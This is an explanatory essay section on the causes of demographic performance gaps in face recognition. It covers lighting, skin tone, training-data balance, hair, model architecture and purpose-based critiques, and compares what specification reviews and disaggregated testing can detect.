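### Cameras, lighting and skin tone

The study came from a US Department of Homeland Security test programme that had been investigating cameras for years. In an earlier experiment, presented by Sirotin and Vemury (2021), the programme combined one matching algorithm with 11 camera systems. When the software compared two photographs of the same person, people with lighter skin tended to get higher scores, but the size of the effect depended on the camera. The algorithm was the same each time, so it can't have been the only cause.

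The programme then looked for traits that predicted scores in 148 combinations of camera and algorithm. Skin lightness improved the prediction in 61% of them. Race improved it in only 6%, and skin lightness also did in all of those. Taller people also tended to score lower, probably because of where the cameras were. A lower score causes an error only if it falls below the threshold, so these results show a risk of false negatives rather than a rate. Cook and colleagues have since found the same pattern in actual failures, where race added nothing once they accounted for skin lightness. The older finding therefore still holds for failures to capture or recognise someone.

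False matches seem to have causes other than dark skin. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews experiments by researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame. Using mugshots of Black men, they compared ordinary pairs of different men with the pairs that the software was most likely to mistake for the same person. If dark skin caused false matches, the easily confused men should have had darker skin, but they had almost the same range of skin tones as the others with two different algorithms. A later experiment that corrected the colours in the photographs gave the same result. Very few of the men had light skin, so the researchers couldn't test the full range, but the results are good reason not to blame skin tone alone for the higher FMR that many studies have found for Black people.

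Bad lighting can cause false matches, because two badly exposed faces lose the details that distinguish them. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) found more false matches when both photographs were too dark or both were too bright. It suggests adjusting the lights for each person so that the brightness of their facial skin falls between 160 and 205, on a scale from 0 to 255. An operator who could adjust the lights but doesn't is responsible for a failure of practice. It is a design failure if the specification requires the same light and exposure for everyone, because the operator then can't correct the problem.

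### Why balanced training data isn't enough

A shortage of women or Black people in the training photographs can't fully explain why face recognition performs worse for them, although people often assume it does. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) cites an early study in which women, Black people and younger people were harder to recognise for every algorithm, including some that didn't learn from training photographs at all. Collecting more photographs may therefore not be enough to close the gap.

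The Florida and Notre Dame researchers tested the idea directly. They took a training set of 59,563 men and 22,499 women and removed men until the numbers were equal. With the most accurate training method, the share of genuine matches that the software missed rose from 0.6% to 0.9% for White women and from 0.2% to 0.35% for White men, so balancing the data made the results slightly worse for both sexes and did not close the gap. With an older training method and a different training set, balancing roughly halved the gap between White women and White men, from 12.5 percentage points to 6.4.

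Another experiment varied the share of women in the training set while keeping its size the same. The table shows the share of genuine matches the software recognised among White people's mugshots.

| Women in the training data | Men recognised | Women recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 94.9% |
| 25% | 99.2% | 96.5% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| 75% | 98.6% | 97.6% |
| All | 90.9% | 97.7% |

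Leaving women out of the training data clearly made the software's results worse for women. But even when women made up 50% of the data, the software still recognised men more often. Raising their share to 75% narrowed the gap, mainly because the results for men got worse.

*Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) found the same for ethnicity. The researchers trained a model on photographs of about 28,000 people, 7,000 from each of four ethnic groups. The error rate was 3.3% for White faces and 6.6% for African faces. When the researchers removed half of the White people from the training data, the error rate for White faces rose to 4.4%, which was still the lowest of the four.

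The error rate also depended on which people stayed in the training data. When the researchers halved the number of African people, the error rate for African faces was 7.2% if they kept the people who scored highest for that ethnicity on a continuous scale, and 10.1% if they kept those who scored lowest. A developer who reports only how many people from each group are in the data therefore leaves out an important factor that can affect error rates.

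Some of the remaining gap could come from the test, if the photographs of one group are harder to match. Test labels can be wrong too. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* corrected a widely used test set that listed a few people under more than one ethnicity. Its researchers trained their models on 1.3 million images balanced across four ethnic groups and were still looking for ways to reduce bias, so balanced data had not solved the problem by August 2026.

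### Hair, resemblance and the gap between the sexes

One cause of women's higher false non-match rate is that the software often has less of the face to compare. In most of the women's mugshots that the Florida and Notre Dame researchers studied, the face filled 25% to 45% of the cropped image, compared with 45% to 70% for men, because women's hair more often covered their ears and the sides of their faces.

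The researchers masked the photographs to show only the area where women's faces usually appear, then chose men's photographs with a similar amount of visible face. With the same software as before, Black and White women had a false non-match rate as low as men's or slightly lower, and the gap between Asian women and men shrank considerably. Sirotin and Vemury found that the time between photographs also mattered. Sex helped to predict scores in 46% of their camera and algorithm combinations, but in fewer than half as many when both photographs were taken on the same day, perhaps because women's appearance changes more over time.

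A passport office could reduce this gap by asking people to move their hair away from their faces. The operator of a street camera can't ask that of people walking past, so if the specification requires the system to recognise them, the same gap becomes a design failure.

Women still had a higher false match rate when the amount of visible face was equal. Matching men and women on facial width, variation in facial height and overall proportions did not noticeably change the gap either. The researchers then grouped similar faces and found that the software rated different women as more alike than different men. The review overstates this finding when it calls female faces "inherently more similar", because the researchers measured similarity with the same algorithm that produced the false matches, and most of the people in its training data were men. Women's faces may be more alike, or the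 algorithm may not have learned what distinguishes them.

A newer version of that algorithm, trained on a different dataset, was more accurate but had the same differences between groups. In NIST's later results, older women from some regions still have the most false matches, which suggests that this problem persists in many products.

### The choice of model

Developers also choose an architecture, the arrangement of layers in a neural network. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) trained 355 models, using 29 architectures with various settings, on sets of celebrity photographs with equal numbers of women and men. For each photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the model rated as more similar than another picture of the same person. They then compared the averages for women and men.

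The gap varied a good deal between architectures, and accuracy did not predict it well. Among reasonably accurate models, the correlation between error and the gap was only 0.11 on one dataset and 0.29 on the other. A developer who picks the most accurate model may therefore overlook one that is nearly as accurate and has a much smaller gap.

The researchers next used an automated search to design new models. On one dataset, their best model was modestly fairer than the best standard model, with a gap of 0.23 compared with 0.27, but slightly less accurate, with an error rate of 3.66% compared with 3.56%. The improvement looked larger on the other dataset, but the paper gives the error rate of a leading comparison model as 4.35% in one place and 11.3% in another.

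Dooley and colleagues conclude that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves", which sounds like a design failure. But buyers hardly ever specify an architecture, and if developers can reduce a gap by trying several architectures and measuring the results for each group, not doing so is a practice failure. The study also didn't apply a face-match threshold, so it provides little evidence about false positives in police searches.

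### Telling programmers to be careful

If many gaps are failures of practice, organisations might try to prevent them by training staff or offering rewards. Cowgill and colleagues tested how well this works in an experiment where about 400 programmers wrote software to predict people's mathematical ability. The programmers applied their software to 20,000 new people whose real test scores the researchers knew. The researchers also changed only the listed sex of some people to see whether the predictions changed.

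One group of programmers received training data that left out some kinds of people, as real data often do. A second group received data without this problem. A third received the flawed data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased, and a fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for missing people. Within every group, the researchers randomly varied how much programmers could earn for good results.

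Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of the benefit came from the programmers' own effort, because those with good data worked longer and responded more to the rewards. The reminder improved accuracy mainly by making predictions more consistent rather than less biased. Programmers who understood the guide reduced bias, so bias was avoidable even with the flawed data. But most of them didn't follow the advice, and their software was worse than that of programmers who had received only the reminder.

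Most participants were students on a machine learning course, and they predicted test scores rather than recognising faces. But the experiment suggests that a manager who gives a team flawed data and asks them to be careful will usually get a biased system. A few skilled people may avoid the bias despite the data, but it is safer to provide better data and test the result.

### When the purpose is the problem

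Some critics argue that the problem with certain uses is their purpose, which neither better development practice nor better design would fix. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2018 that the effort to fix bias distracts from asking whether a system should exist at all. In 2019 Luke Stark compared face recognition to plutonium because he considered it too dangerous for all but a few tightly controlled uses. Os Keyes objected in 2018 that software that infers gender treats gender as binary and visible on the body, which harms transgender people even if the software does well on its own tests.

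The general argument has four steps:

1. A system can harm people by working correctly. If cameras identify everyone at a protest, some people will stay away from the next one.
2. Equal accuracy doesn't remove this harm and can spread it. If the cameras recognise 95% of White protesters and 70% of Black protesters, closing the gap by improving the software means identifying more Black protesters.
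3. For some uses, the harm outweighs the benefits, and no realistic safeguard would change that.
4. Nobody should deploy a system for those uses, whatever its error rates.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Most of the disagreement is about the third, and the strongest reply is that the answer depends on how the technology is used. The Home Office argues that searching custody photographs helps police identify suspects faster, and identify missing or dead people when other methods wouldn't be appropriate or effective. Someone could accept that and still oppose scanning a protest with the same algorithm. Critics can answer that once police have the software and the database, adding new uses is easy. Whether police add them depends on the law and on who enforces it, so the ease of adding uses is a reason to examine safeguards closely but doesn't prove that they must fail.

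Another reply is that rejecting a system leaves the existing method in place. Witnesses and police officers also misidentify people, and may do so more often for some groups. This is a good argument for comparing the software with what it would replace. The argument is much weaker when the software does something nobody could do before, such as checking every face in a crowd against a list of thousands.

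There is some evidence for and against the claim that measuring bias is a distraction. After Gender Shades, IBM tried to fix the gap by assembling a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photographs, but it didn't get the consent of the people in them, which created a new privacy problem. Campaigners also used the study as evidence against selling face recognition to police. In June 2020, during protests against racism, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police.

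Dooley and colleagues, who work on reducing bias, concede that whether a system can be made fairer "is a different question" from whether anyone should use it. An error-rate test can't settle the second question, so an organisation should decide whether the purpose is acceptable before it pays for the test. Otherwise, the money already spent will become an argument for going ahead.

### Which check can find which cause

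An ethics review or impact assessment can examine a system's specification, while disaggregated testing measures how the finished system performs for each demographic group. Some causes of performance gaps can be found by only one of these methods.

| Cause | What a review of the specification can find | What measurement can find |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful purpose | Whether the use is acceptable even without errors | Nothing decisive |
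| Categories that leave people out | Who has no correct category | Nothing, if the test uses the same categories |
| A face detector that misses dark skin | Little, unless a reviewer knows the component | The gap, if the photographs are realistic |
| An algorithm that confuses women with each other | Nothing | The gap in false matches |
| Unbalanced training data | Who is missing | Whether adding them reduced the gap |
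| One threshold for everyone | Which error does more harm, and to whom | Both error rates for each group |
| A camera or light that suits only some people | Whether anyone can adjust it | Failures by skin tone and height |
| Outdated software | Whether anyone has a duty to update it | Whether the new version has a smaller gap |

Only a review can find a harmful purpose or a missing category, because testers take the system's purpose and categories as given. Only measurement can reliably find a faulty detector or an algorithm that confuses women with each other, since the documents for a good product and a bad one may look the same. Red-teamers might notice either problem by chance, but someone would still have to measure it. The last four causes need both review and measurement. For example, a reviewer can see that a contract doesn't require updates, but can't tell whether the next version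 will be fairer.

When a test finds a gap, the team can check whether a different choice would have removed it by changing one thing at a time and repeating the test on the same people, as Cook and colleagues did with the face detectors. It should try the current software version, a different detector, better lighting and another supplier's algorithm, and record both types of error for each group every time. If one of these changes removes the gap and the specification allows it, the team can make the change and launch. If none does, the people who wrote the specification have to reconsider the sensor, the threshold or the task, rather than leave the developers to keep adjusting the model.
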